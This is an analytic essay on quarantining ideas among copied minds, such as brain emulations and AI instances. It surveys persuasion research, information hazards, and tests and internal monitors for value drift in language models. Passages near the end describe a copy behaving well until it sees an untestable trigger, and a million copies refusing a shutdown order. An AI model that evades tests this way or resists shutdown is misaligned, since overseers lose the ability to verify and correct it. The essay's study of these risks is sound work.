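# Quarantining ideas and information within populations of copied minds

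## Copied minds and why a single idea can reach all of them

A copied mind is a mind that runs as software and that its operator can duplicate exactly. The term covers emulated human brains and AI systems. Such minds are easy to multiply, but the copies share the same weaknesses, so an argument, a religion or a piece of dangerous knowledge that changes one of them may change all the rest. One proposed safeguard is staged exposure, in which a few copies are exposed to a new idea first and someone uses the result to decide whether the others may hear it too. Until then, the idea and the exposed copies are quarantined from everyone else.

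The literature on this is small and mostly speculative. It grew out of work on what an economy or government of copied minds would look like, and in the last few years part of it has started to describe software that people use.

### Two kinds of copied mind

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches the brain's outputs by reproducing the causal processes inside it, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that matches the outputs by other means is only a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report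 that there was none. The difference matters for any plan to test ideas on a copy, because an imitation might be unmoved by an argument that would have converted the person.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method can yet record individual signals from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The work has got furthest in small animals. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) recounts. The replica cannot alter its own connections, so it cannot form memories or pick up beliefs. Stanford researchers have announced plans for a digital twin of the human brain, but they still have five years of data to collect, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims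 to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible.

The copied minds that exist today are AI models. A model such as Anthropic's Claude consists of weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anthropic runs many instances of the model at once. They all use the same weights, but each has its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation it is working from. In a statement that Willison (2024) posted, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loads the same model file from a "frozen pristine copy" and that the file never changes. Whether an instance has experiences is disputed, but the answer matters much less for how an idea travels among the copies than for what anyone owes them.

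### Copies, saved states and resets

A copy here means one running instance of a copied mind. It starts out identical to the original, and the two then diverge. *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Hanson (2016) forecasting a society of emulated people ("ems"), describes a new em as having exactly the memories and mental habits of the old one, but different experiences from then on.

The kind of mind determines where differences between copies are stored. In an emulation that could learn, experience would change the emulated brain, and after some years two copies of one person might vote for different parties. In an AI instance of the kind Clinton described, the weights stay the same and the differences are in the context. They are lost when the conversation ends, unless someone keeps notes for later instances or trains a new model on the transcript.

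A saved state is a stored snapshot of a mind from which fresh copies can start. Hanson expects that ems could afford to store one at least every five minutes of their own experienced time. To reset a copy is to replace it with a fresh one from an earlier saved state. This erases everything that has happened to the copy since then, so it removes a fanatical conviction along with any new skill learned the same afternoon. Opening a new conversation with an AI model does roughly the same thing, so AI models are reset routinely.

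Resets appeal to people who worry about value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not have approved of. One reason to be careful with the term is that growing up involves many changes a younger self would have disliked.

### Why likeness changes the risk

People differ in temperament, upbringing and what they have recently read, so a pamphlet that converts one reader bores another and irritates a third. Although nobody designed it as a protection, this variety makes it harder for a single idea to persuade everyone.

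Suppose an argument has a 1 percent chance of converting any given mind, and a million minds hear it. If they respond independently, about 10,000 will convert, give or take a hundred or two. If they are instead exact duplicates in the same circumstances and respond alike, there is a 99 percent chance that none will convert and a 1 percent chance that all million will. The average number of converts is 10,000 in both cases, but only the duplicates face a real risk of all converting at once.

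Real copies would fall somewhere between independence and lockstep. If each of N minds converts with probability p, and the responses of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of converts is Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). The second factor grows with the size of the population. With a million minds, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 100 to more than 31,000. Divergence between copies lowers the correlation, as does the randomness with which language models usually pick their words, but in a large population even a modest correlation is enough for the danger to be real.

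The calculation assumes that the argument arises by accident, but an adversary could make the risk worse by searching for one that works. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that someone with exact copies could experiment on them to find psychological weak points, perfect an attack, and then use it on an "entire copy clan". If an attacker tries 500 different arguments on a single copy, each with the same 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99 percent if the attempts are independent. In a varied population, the successful argument would still have only about a 1 percent chance of persuading each of the other individuals, but it would probably work on most of a group of duplicates.

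Resets also help the attacker. A person who has heard forty failed pitches will be on guard for the next one, but a copy restarted from the same saved state meets every pitch as if it were the first. The attacker may not even need to steal anything if the target is a commercial AI model, because each new conversation runs on the same weights as everybody else's, although the company may notice the attempts.

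Anthropic treats a version of this as a practical concern. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, gives several reasons why the model should be slow to act on its own unusual conclusions. Someone may be deliberately deceiving it, which is hard to detect from inside one conversation. Its mistakes can also be "duplicated across conversations", which makes them harder to correct than one employee's error of judgment. The passage concerns drastic actions more than beliefs, but its reasoning also applies to beliefs, since a chain of plausible steps that misleads one instance could mislead the others.

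An idea can reach every copy without passing between them. Many copies may read the same document, or the idea may be present in a mind before it is copied. Hanson expects ems to save on training by preparing one copy and then duplicating it, so every duplicate would start with whatever that copy came to believe during its training. Ideas can also spread through contact between copies. Hanson forecasts that ems will trust copies of the same person more than people today trust their families or identical twins, which would make them more receptive to a fellow copy's ideas. AI instances already work together. Anthropic describes one Claude directing others as subagents, and asks it to treat what they send back as information, never as orders. This rule guards against commands hidden in a subagent's output but gives less protection against bad arguments, since an argument is a kind of information.

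A correct proof or a justified moral complaint would spread through a population of copies in the same way as a false or harmful idea, and a safeguard that slows false or harmful ideas slows these too.

### What copying gives back

When a human community adopts a new religion, no unchanged copy of the community remains. Historians can argue about what it would otherwise have become and compare it with its neighbours, but the neighbours were different to begin with. If its members come to regret the change, they cannot go back, because the people they used to be no longer exist.

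Copied minds have both things that the community lacks. If an operator starts two copies from the same saved state and lets only one hear an argument, later differences between them come from the argument, from other differences in their experiences, or from chance. Running several pairs with matched experiences makes it much easier to tell which. Close duplicates tend to respond alike, which makes a population of them fragile but also means that a handful of trials can reveal a lot about a million of them. Trials would reveal much less if the minds responded independently. An attacker rehearsing an attack and a defender testing for one would run the same experiment, and it matters a good deal who runs it first.

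The unexposed version can also serve as a judge. To protect digital minds from harmful changes, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states could review the effects of a later modification and approve or veto it. If the result is bad, the operator can restart the mind from before the exposure. This only works if the saved state really predates the idea, and it doesn't undo anything the mind did in the meantime.

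### From resets to staged exposure

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gave an early account of resets as a way to keep beliefs steady. He argues that competition among emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Much of the argument is about productivity. An employer could save a worker's state at its sharpest, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. This works only if the copies do not object, and Shulman thinks some would not. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a duplicate elsewhere, slightly more than took the opposite view.

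The same process could produce minds with dependable loyalties. An organisation could put copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software, and then start as many more as it wanted. Experience might still change them, so each copy would serve for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, "preventing ideological drift". Shulman imagines armies, bureaucracies and police forces staffed this way, and says they could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. The paper is about emulations, but a talk Shulman gave in Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

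This is a blunt defence against ideas. It replaces the copy before any idea has had long to influence it, without examining the idea.

Hanson forecasts a similar population with less central direction. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans, so most of a vast workforce would share the temperaments of about a thousand people. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end by its close. Hanson also describes a method close to staged exposure, for an em that wants to convince another without revealing a secret. Each em puts a spur into a sealed "safe", the two spurs talk freely, and a single bit comes out, showing whether the second em would agree if it knew what the first one knows.

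Hanson is sceptical of Shulman's larger claim. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he objects that values may not sit in a separable part of a mind where an operator can hold them fixed. Parts of a large system that adapt to different local conditions tend to develop different values too, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Drawing every worker from one central copy also reduces innovation, because copies that have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, and the copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson adds that property rights, contracts and trade already secure most of the cooperation that Shulman wants from shared values. The objection about innovation seems to me the strongest, because it applies to any scheme that resets copies often, and what copies learn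 is the main reason to keep them running.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss that difficulty in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines whether advanced AI could let an institution keep the same goals for millions of years. Digital storage can preserve a description of those goals without error, but the minds that act on it have to learn about a changing world. If their values resemble human ones, spread across many habits and intuitions, learning may shift them. The institution could easily reset these minds, but constant resets would keep them from acting competently, so it needs some way to let them take in new knowledge. When many copies must absorb an important piece of information, one option is to expose some of them first and test whether their goals have changed.

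The three give two warnings about all of these methods. Frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and perhaps also if they were AI systems. The methods can also block changes that come from reflection and better information as easily as they block the corruption that most people would want to prevent.

Exposing some copies to an idea first is one item in a list in *AGI and Lock-in*, and the proposal leaves much unresolved. Someone has to choose which ideas to test this way, preferably without being won over by them. Someone also has to run the trial and distinguish a copy that an argument has corrupted from a copy that has learned something. The exposed copies may talk, and the others can infer something about an idea just from knowing it is under quarantine. The copies kept waiting may want to hear the argument for themselves, and they can fairly ask what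 entitles the gatekeeper, whoever decides what to hold back and for how long, to refuse them.

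## Which ideas might be quarantined, and what kind of harm each does

Some ideas hurt the mind that takes them in, leaving it distressed, deluded or fanatical. Others, such as instructions for making a weapon, leave the reader unharmed but do damage when someone follows them. A doctrine may do little harm until a large part of the population believes it. These three kinds of harm need different kinds of evidence. Staged exposure, which tries an idea on a few copies first, is good at finding only the first kind, because it can only reveal harm that appears in those copies.

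A gatekeeper might hold back four classes of ideas: true but harmful information, false but persuasive arguments, religions and ideologies that spread themselves, and sound arguments that change what a mind values. An idea can belong to more than one class and do more than one kind of harm.

### True information that does harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. He excludes false information because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. A false creed is therefore not an information hazard, however much damage it does, although a true report of what the creed says can be. Bostrom imagines a man called Bob who believes a scripture completely and intends to obey it, but does not know that it commands him to drink sea water.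 Telling Bob about that passage would give him true information that could make him very ill.

Bostrom sorts information hazards into about thirty types, several of which directly harm the person who receives the information. A neuropsychological hazard exploits a quirk of the brain's structure. In 1997 a flashing explosion in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance. A trial on copies could catch a hazard like that, at least for the brain it tested, since exact copies of one child would probably all react or all be fine. Bad news is a psychological reaction hazard. Bostrom's example is a dying mother whose son has just been killed in a war. A trial would show her copies in agony, but that would not settle whether to tell her, because on some accounts of well-being it is worse to live in ignorance of what one cares about most. A mindset hazard changes a person's whole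 outlook. Nietzsche feared, for example, that too much history would sap the appetite for living. Such a change might take far longer to appear than any trial would last.

Knowledge can also make whoever has it a target, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it, would be an example if its reasoning held. A sealed trial would miss this hazard, because the exposed copy's enemies cannot reach it there.

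Dangerous technical knowledge does harm when someone uses it. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the rest. A copy that reads either kind of material will probably be unharmed and behave as before, but that doesn't show what others will do with the knowledge. Suppose one copy in 100,000 would misuse it, perhaps because of a grievance picked up since the copies diverged. A trial with 20 copies would miss the danger more than 99.9 percent of the time, and releasing the material to a million copies would produce about ten misusers. The gatekeeper could instead ask an exposed copy, under guard, what it could now build. This would measure how much the material helps, but it would also create the dangerous expertise in at least one mind, and resetting that copy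 afterwards would remove the expertise only if nothing had leaked.

True information can also do harm when many people act on it. Bostrom describes hundreds of drivers on their way to a music festival who reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each has a two-thirds chance of remembering the way. If the first two cars turn the same way, it makes sense for the third driver to follow them, even if they remember a different route, and the same is true for everyone behind. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two are both wrong, in which case nobody arrives and the organisers cancel the festival. If thick fog hid the other cars, about two thirds of the drivers would get there, and the rest could follow the sound of the music. Seeing the other cars helps each driver individually, so a trial on a single driver would suggest that the information is beneficial.

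### False arguments that persuade anyway

A false argument has an untrue premise or a step that does not follow. It becomes a candidate for quarantine when many of those who hear it accept it anyway. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams, a philosopher, points out that even a perfectly rational person can end up with false beliefs if they see selective evidence or trust the wrong people. A copy in a trial is in this position if it hears only what the gatekeeper lets in.

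A trial can measure how many exposed copies an argument converts, but that number doesn't show whether the argument is false, because a correct proof might convert just as many. Some claims can be checked independently. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a forecast of tomorrow's prices can be compared with the actual prices a day later. Arguments about God, justice or what a mind should want can rarely be checked this way, and they are the most likely to alter a copy's loyalties.

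### How strong persuasion could become

The harm false arguments can do depends on how persuasive they can get. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has worried that software will eventually produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion, fitted to any audience, so that nobody could join a discussion without putting their values at risk. Dai thinks attack is easier than defence, because an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now agrees, and can train an AI to get better at it. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a good definition of the difference. Cutting off contact would protect people from manipulation, but it would also end the conversations through which their moral views develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, adds that movements would use such tools on their own members as well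 as on outsiders, and expects fewer and stronger ideologies as a result.

Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks persuasion will probably improve gradually, and that defences will improve too. The recipient of a message may also have an AI, and spotting a message designed to mislead should take about as much skill as designing it. The recipient's AI could warn that a letter was one-sided and offer the best case against it. This helps less if the case against it is just as manipulative, and it fails if the letter fools the AI too.

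Williams is more sceptical about persuasion in general. On this view, people reject most claims that do not fit their existing beliefs, unless the claim comes with a good argument or from a source they have reason to trust. Even good arguments move them only a little, and the effect fades.

Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can change people's views considerably. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversations with chatbots shifted political views by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate. Because the experiment compared conversations with a video, it is weak evidence about whether AI systems or humans argue better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made a fairer comparison across nearly 19,000 text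 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human. The AI systems moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of humans.

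The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much of what they heard was false. This weakens any trial that relies on exposed copies to report that someone has misled them. The findings also suggest that, instead of banning a message, a gatekeeper could slow it down to give the copies time to check each claim.

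Most of the effect wears off. Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. Copying could remove this protection, because an operator could save a copy straight after the conversation, when the argument was most convincing, and start others from that state. Copies would also be easier to reach. The researchers paid people for their attention during conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas an operator could put every copy through the same conversation.

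Behaviour needs to be measured as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely on average to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. However, the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), which tested AI agents, reports no reliable link between how easily an agent changed its stance and how much its later behaviour changed in coding and web research. A gatekeeper who only interviewed the exposed copies could therefore miss a change in what they do.

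Across two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief warning cut the persuasive effect by about 48 percent. Most research in this area concerns public policy and participants in the US and UK, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes, so it cannot show how far an AI could shift someone's religion or deepest commitments. On present evidence, Dai's fear looks overstated for people who can leave a conversation and recover from its effects, but it is more plausible for copies whose operator controls what they hear and remember.

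### Religions and ideologies that spread themselves

A self-spreading idea leads those who adopt it to pass it on. The usual example is a religion that tells believers to convert others, and some writers call such ideas mind viruses. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Williams says the comparison is trivial if it means only that ideas pass from person to person, as Einstein's theories of relativity did among physicists, and wrong if it means that a doctrine's content is enough to make people spread it. Christian doctrine calls on believers to evangelise, yet only a tiny fraction of more than two billion Christians do, while people work hard to promote other belief systems that don't require this. Williams thinks they do so because groups give status and trust to members who promote the group's beliefs.

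If this is right, a trial on a few isolated copies could badly underestimate a religion's influence. An exposed copy with no fellow believers to impress might find the doctrine mildly interesting but carry on as before. The trial would need enough exposed copies to form a community, and enough time for rewards and rivalries to develop. It is unclear whether AI copies would care about status as people do. Copies of one mind might need less encouragement to adopt a religion, if they trust one another as much as Hanson expects.

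The harm some doctrines do depends more directly on how many copies believe them. A creed might forbid work on every tenth day. One believer would cause a small scheduling problem, but a million who share a calendar could shut down the power grid they run. Another creed might tell its followers to be honest and helpful until they are a majority, and then to take charge. The ten copies exposed to it in a trial would be sincerely honest and helpful. A gatekeeper could find the rule about taking charge by reading the doctrine, but could not find rules that believers invent later.

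Bostrom's typology covers ideologies only when true information does harm by combining with false or incomplete beliefs, as in Bob's case. Such an ideological hazard can arise without bad intentions, because an idea can interact with a society's existing beliefs and institutions to produce a result nobody wanted. Good ideologies can also transform a society. Bostrom mentions the American civil rights movement, and adds that a radical ideology may be especially appropriate where the existing order includes slavery or religious persecution. A gatekeeper who quarantined ideas for being radical would protect the existing order whether it was good or bad.

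### Sound arguments that change values

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Many sound arguments give a mind new facts without changing its aims. For example, someone who already cares about suffering may stop boiling lobsters alive after learning that they probably feel pain. Other arguments challenge the concern about suffering itself.

Evolutionary debunking arguments may be of this kind. They start from the premise that natural selection shaped many of our moral attitudes, such as caring more about our own children than about strangers' children. Selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those attitudes were correct. So our finding them compelling is weak evidence that they are correct, and we should hold them less firmly. Philosophers disagree about whether this works. Constructivists, who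 think moral truth depends on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements, can reply that there is no independent truth that our evolved attitudes could have failed to match. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, connects these arguments to the question of what values AI systems should have, and favours a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views influence decisions.

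Suppose one of these arguments is sound, and a gatekeeper tries it on ten copies. Nine come back caring less about their own clan and more about strangers. A clever fallacy could have produced the same result. Unexposed copies might object to the change, which would make it count as value drift, but they would not have heard the reasons for it (although refusing to listen can be rational). The gatekeeper would learn from the trial that the argument changes values, but not whether the new values are better.

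### Three hard cases

Suppose the deepest value of a population of copies is a rule for sharing resources fairly, and one copy proves that the rule contradicts itself. The proof is an information hazard, because it is true and painful to those who understand it, and it is also a sound argument that changes values. A computer can check every step, but the exposed copies may still be distressed. They may also give up different parts of the rule, because the contradiction shows that some part must be dropped but not which one. On a psychological test, these reactions could look like a mental breakdown. Keeping the proof secret would leave the copies calm but committed to a rule that nobody can follow, and anyone who knew about the flaw could use it to justify almost any division of resources. A trial would still be useful, because it could show the gatekeeper how to break the news.

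Suppose a new religion makes exposed copies kinder and less obedient. They comfort their colleagues, share credit and refuse orders they think are cruel. The trial has detected these effects, but the gatekeeper still has to decide whether they are harmful. An employer may see a loss of control, while the copies' colleagues see an improvement. The employer's worry is not necessarily selfish, because if the copies are AI systems whose values nobody has been able to verify, people may depend on their obedience to correct mistakes. A million kind copies that all refused the same shutdown order could be dangerous. But if the gatekeeper treats all disobedience as damage, no religion that puts conscience above orders could pass.

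The hardest case is a true report that the gatekeeper has been mistreating copies, for instance by running painful trials and then resetting the victims. Copies that read it become upset, trust the gatekeeper less, stop cooperating and want to tell everyone. A screen for harmful self-spreading ideas would flag all of these reactions. The report even seems to fit the definition of an information hazard, since it is true and could help the copies act against the gatekeeper. Bostrom considers a similar case, in which the police learn something that leads them to a criminal. This is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view, but Bostrom does not count the possibility of rightful harm as a risk. By that reasoning, the prospect that the copies will hold the gatekeeper to account is no reason to suppress the report.

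The report could also endanger the copies that read it. When Stalin's wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed the death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and the state later executed them after a supposedly unrelated trial. A gatekeeper who could reset copies could silence witnesses more quietly, by restoring them to a state saved before they read the report and calling it treatment. The exposed copies' reactions would not show whether the gatekeeper was containing a malicious rumour or hiding a crime. Someone other than the gatekeeper would have to find out whether the report was true.

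## How staged exposure works, step by step

Nobody seems to have run a staged exposure from start to finish. But *AGI and Lock-in* describes many of the tests it would need, and researchers have built several of the parts for current AI models, mostly for other purposes. An invented example shows how the parts would fit together.

Suppose a million copies of one mind look after old people in their homes. The carers have diverged over several years of work, but they still share a short statement of values, which includes keeping promises. Then a new doctrine starts to spread among them, which holds that a promise binds only as long as the recipient would still want it kept if they knew all the facts. A carer who has promised a widow not to tell her daughter about a fall may accept the doctrine, decide that the widow would no longer want the secret kept if she understood the risks, and ring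 the daughter. Breaking the promise for this reason could be moral progress or a convenient excuse.

### A trial from start to finish

The procedure begins when someone flags the doctrine, probably because a carer has acted on it and a client has complained. The gatekeeper should therefore assume that a few copies have already encountered it. Those carers go into quarantine with the text, and the gatekeeper sets a deadline for ending the trial.

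Next the gatekeeper chooses saved states, preferably that morning's, from sixty carers in varied postings and starts two copies from each. One copy in each pair hears the doctrine and the other serves as a control. Starting every copy from one old, trusted state would be simpler, but the result would apply mainly to that state, and the carers now at work have had years to pick up grievances and attachments.

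The unexposed copies serve as controls, so they should spend the afternoon discussing a familiar doctrine with the same teacher. Otherwise the gatekeeper may blame the new doctrine for an effect of philosophy in general. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three language models moved away from their usual assistant persona during conversations. The models stayed close to it when users asked coding and practical questions, but moved away when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. An afternoon of moral philosophy might unsettle a carer in the same way, whatever the doctrine.

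Examiners then question both groups and watch them work, including on simulated visits to a widow who has fallen. They need both kinds of evidence because stated positions and behaviour can shift by different amounts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, put the same questions to AI models before and after a task, and also gave them jobs where each choice of action implied a position. After debates about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7 percent of cases and its behaviour in 40.6 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated position had shifted in 24.9 percent of cases and its behaviour in 40 percent, so interviews alone would have made it look much steadier than it was. When one model set out to persuade another, stated positions moved early in the conversation, while behaviour kept shifting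 as the conversation went on. A trial that stopped after an hour could therefore miss much of the change in the carers' behaviour.

Two groups of carers will differ a little even if neither has heard anything new. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this problem in AI models by calibrating the test. The tester first compares two samples of the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then induces a change of known strength to check that the test detects it. If a later test finds nothing, the tester states how large a change it could have missed.

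For the carers, this means first running pairs in which neither copy hears the doctrine. Suppose that in the real trial, 6 of the 60 unexposed copies and 21 of the 60 exposed copies ring the daughter. If the copies decide independently, two unexposed groups would seldom differ by more than six or seven, so chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 15. Finding no change would not rule out a rarer effect. If the doctrine appealed to only 5 percent of carers, or 50,000 of the million, a sample of 60 exposed copies would include none of them about one time in twenty.

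The examiners should also score each value separately. When Kaplan trained two small models on subtly harmful medical advice, the models changed mainly in particular traits, such as self-interest, and a single overall score would not have shown this. A converted carer might be just as patient as before, and just as truthful except about promises.

Finally, the gatekeeper releases the doctrine, holds it or discards it. Release can happen in stages, first to a thousand carers and then to fifty thousand, so that any effects that appear only in large groups have a chance to show up. Holding makes sense if the results are unclear and a longer trial could settle them. Discarding the doctrine means resetting or isolating the exposed copies and preventing the others from encountering it. If a decision cannot wait, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests choosing an option that is definitely not catastrophic,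 even if it may not be the best. In this example, the carers could ask the widow again.

### Telling drift from learning

A carer may also start ringing daughters after learning that a fall can be the first sign of a stroke. That change in behavior would not be value drift. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons for suspecting that a mind's values have drifted after it took in new information.

One test for drift is plain contradiction. If the original values were clear enough for any sensible listener to see that the exposed copy now wants something incompatible with them, the copy has almost certainly drifted. A carer who announced that promises are for fools would fail this test. Converts to the doctrine would probably pass, because they still say they keep their promises and disagree only about which promises are in force. The test misses any doctrine that keeps the words of a value but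 changes their meaning. It also assumes the original statement of values was right, so a mind that once promised to obey every order and later thought better of it would count as damaged.

Another reason for suspicion is that a less-informed version of the same mind objects. For example, an unexposed carer reads a short but faithful summary of what the exposed carers now want, or of how they reason, and is confident that they have broken a rule it never wanted broken. The remedy is to have less-informed copies supervise and test the more-informed ones. They can question an exposed copy closely about parts of its reasoning without hearing all of it. The institution can also have some limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make an unexposed copy object.

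The verdict then depends heavily on who writes the summary. "They break their promises to old women" and "they stop widows from dying alone on the kitchen floor" might both accurately describe the same copies. A judge who sees only a summary is safer from the argument, but may reject a good change because the reasons for it take longer to explain. The judge may also approve a corrupted copy because its goals sound admirable in two sentences.

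The remaining sign is that the verdict depends on something the copies themselves think should not matter, such as the order in which they heard the arguments. Suppose half the exposed carers first hear about a promise to a friend who has since changed his mind, and the other half first hear about a swindler who persuades a carer that a client would surely want her savings moved. By the end of the day both groups have heard both stories, but most of the first group accept the doctrine and most of the second reject it, so something other than its merits has influenced them.

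*AGI and Lock-in* recommends starting many fresh copies for important decisions and giving each one the evidence in a different order, with a different summary. The copies can compare their conclusions and advise on which summaries to give to further copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this to remove much, though perhaps not all, of the arbitrariness. The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of arguments. Sixty copies could cover all 24 orders of four arguments, but not all 720 orders of six.

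An argument that misleads everyone in every order would pass this test. In a Google DeepMind experiment, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026, *Consistency Is Not Validity*) trained a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding it for arguments that it judged to be better. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3 percent of the ambiguous dilemmas in one benchmark before training and 6.6 percent afterwards, but its judgement did not improve to match. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before and accepted a user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. A gatekeeper who relied on the order test could therefore approve whatever made the carers most decisive.

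A majority vote among many copies has a similar weakness. It removes effectively random drift, because a few copies that drift in different directions are outvoted, but it does nothing about a doctrine that pulls most copies the same way. That is the main danger when they all descend from one mind. An idea that fails any of these tests deserves a closer look, but passing all of them is weak evidence that it is safe.

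### Monitoring a mind without hearing the argument

A copy that had turned against the institution might also pass tests of behaviour by behaving well until it was sure that nobody was testing it. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that testers at least as capable as the copy would notice any flaw that gave the test away, and could fix it. However, the copy could wait for a signal that the testers cannot produce. For example, it could resolve to act only after seeing the prime factors of a particular, very large number. The testers may be unable to find those factors, in which case no simulated visit would include them, but the copy could check them by multiplying.

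This is one reason to look inside the mind as well. A supervisor could monitor parts of a copy's thinking where a large change in its goals would show up, without seeing the argument that caused the change. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built something like this for four language models in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They gave each model neutral prompts and recorded its internal activity along seven directions corresponding to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Then they trained the models further on various material, some of which made them behave badly on unrelated questions, and measured how far the activity had moved. On new material, the monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous versions of the models and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm by the time the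 bad behaviour passed the danger threshold.

Those error rates are low, but a monitor for a million carers would need lower ones. If one carer in a thousand had drifted, a false alarm rate of 2 percent would produce about twenty false alarms for every real case. Nghiem and colleagues also found that harmless training can cause large internal changes, and that the monitor may need recalibrating for new kinds of model or training. They calibrated it on known examples of bad behaviour, which nobody has for a new doctrine about promises. If the gatekeeper supplied the examples, the monitor would reflect the gatekeeper's opinion of the doctrine.

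Internal readings can still reveal changes that don't show in behaviour. One of Kaplan's models could reason step by step before answering. As the share of harmful advice in its training rose to three quarters, its internal state shifted steadily, but its answers stayed as good as those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily too. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions. Apparently, thinking first overrode its altered inclinations. A converted carer might likewise behave normally with time to reflect but quite differently when a client calls at three in the morning, so the examiners should test both situations.

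Nghiem and Kaplan changed their models by training them, but a carer who hears an argument is more like a model in the middle of a conversation. The measure Lu and colleagues developed works during conversations. They also used it to keep a model's internal activity within its normal range, which reduced harmful and bizarre responses without making the model less capable. A gatekeeper with a stronger version of this technique might be able to make a carer immune to good arguments as well as bad ones.

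Once the gatekeeper has discarded an idea, the job of keeping it away from other copies can go to a system too simple to be persuaded. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests weak AI systems that recognise the troublesome argument so that others can avoid it, much as a spam filter recognises an advertisement without wanting the product. Such a system would probably block criticism of the doctrine as well, since criticism uses the same words. (An institution could also refuse to investigate new philosophical ideas at all.)

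### Who tests the testers

Testers have to talk to the exposed carers, and a carer who has come to a new view about promises will want to explain it to them. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that the information being tested may cause value drift in the testers too. It argues that if even a few testers remain unaffected and suspect what has happened, they can raise the alarm, and the institution can then reset both the tested copies and the testers.

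That may be too much to hope for if the testers are copies of the carers. Suppose the argument persuades nine carers in ten. If ten testers respond independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one resists. If all ten respond alike, the chance is only 10 percent. A lone tester who objects may also be hard to tell apart from one who misunderstood the argument, especially when the other nine are in charge of the report.

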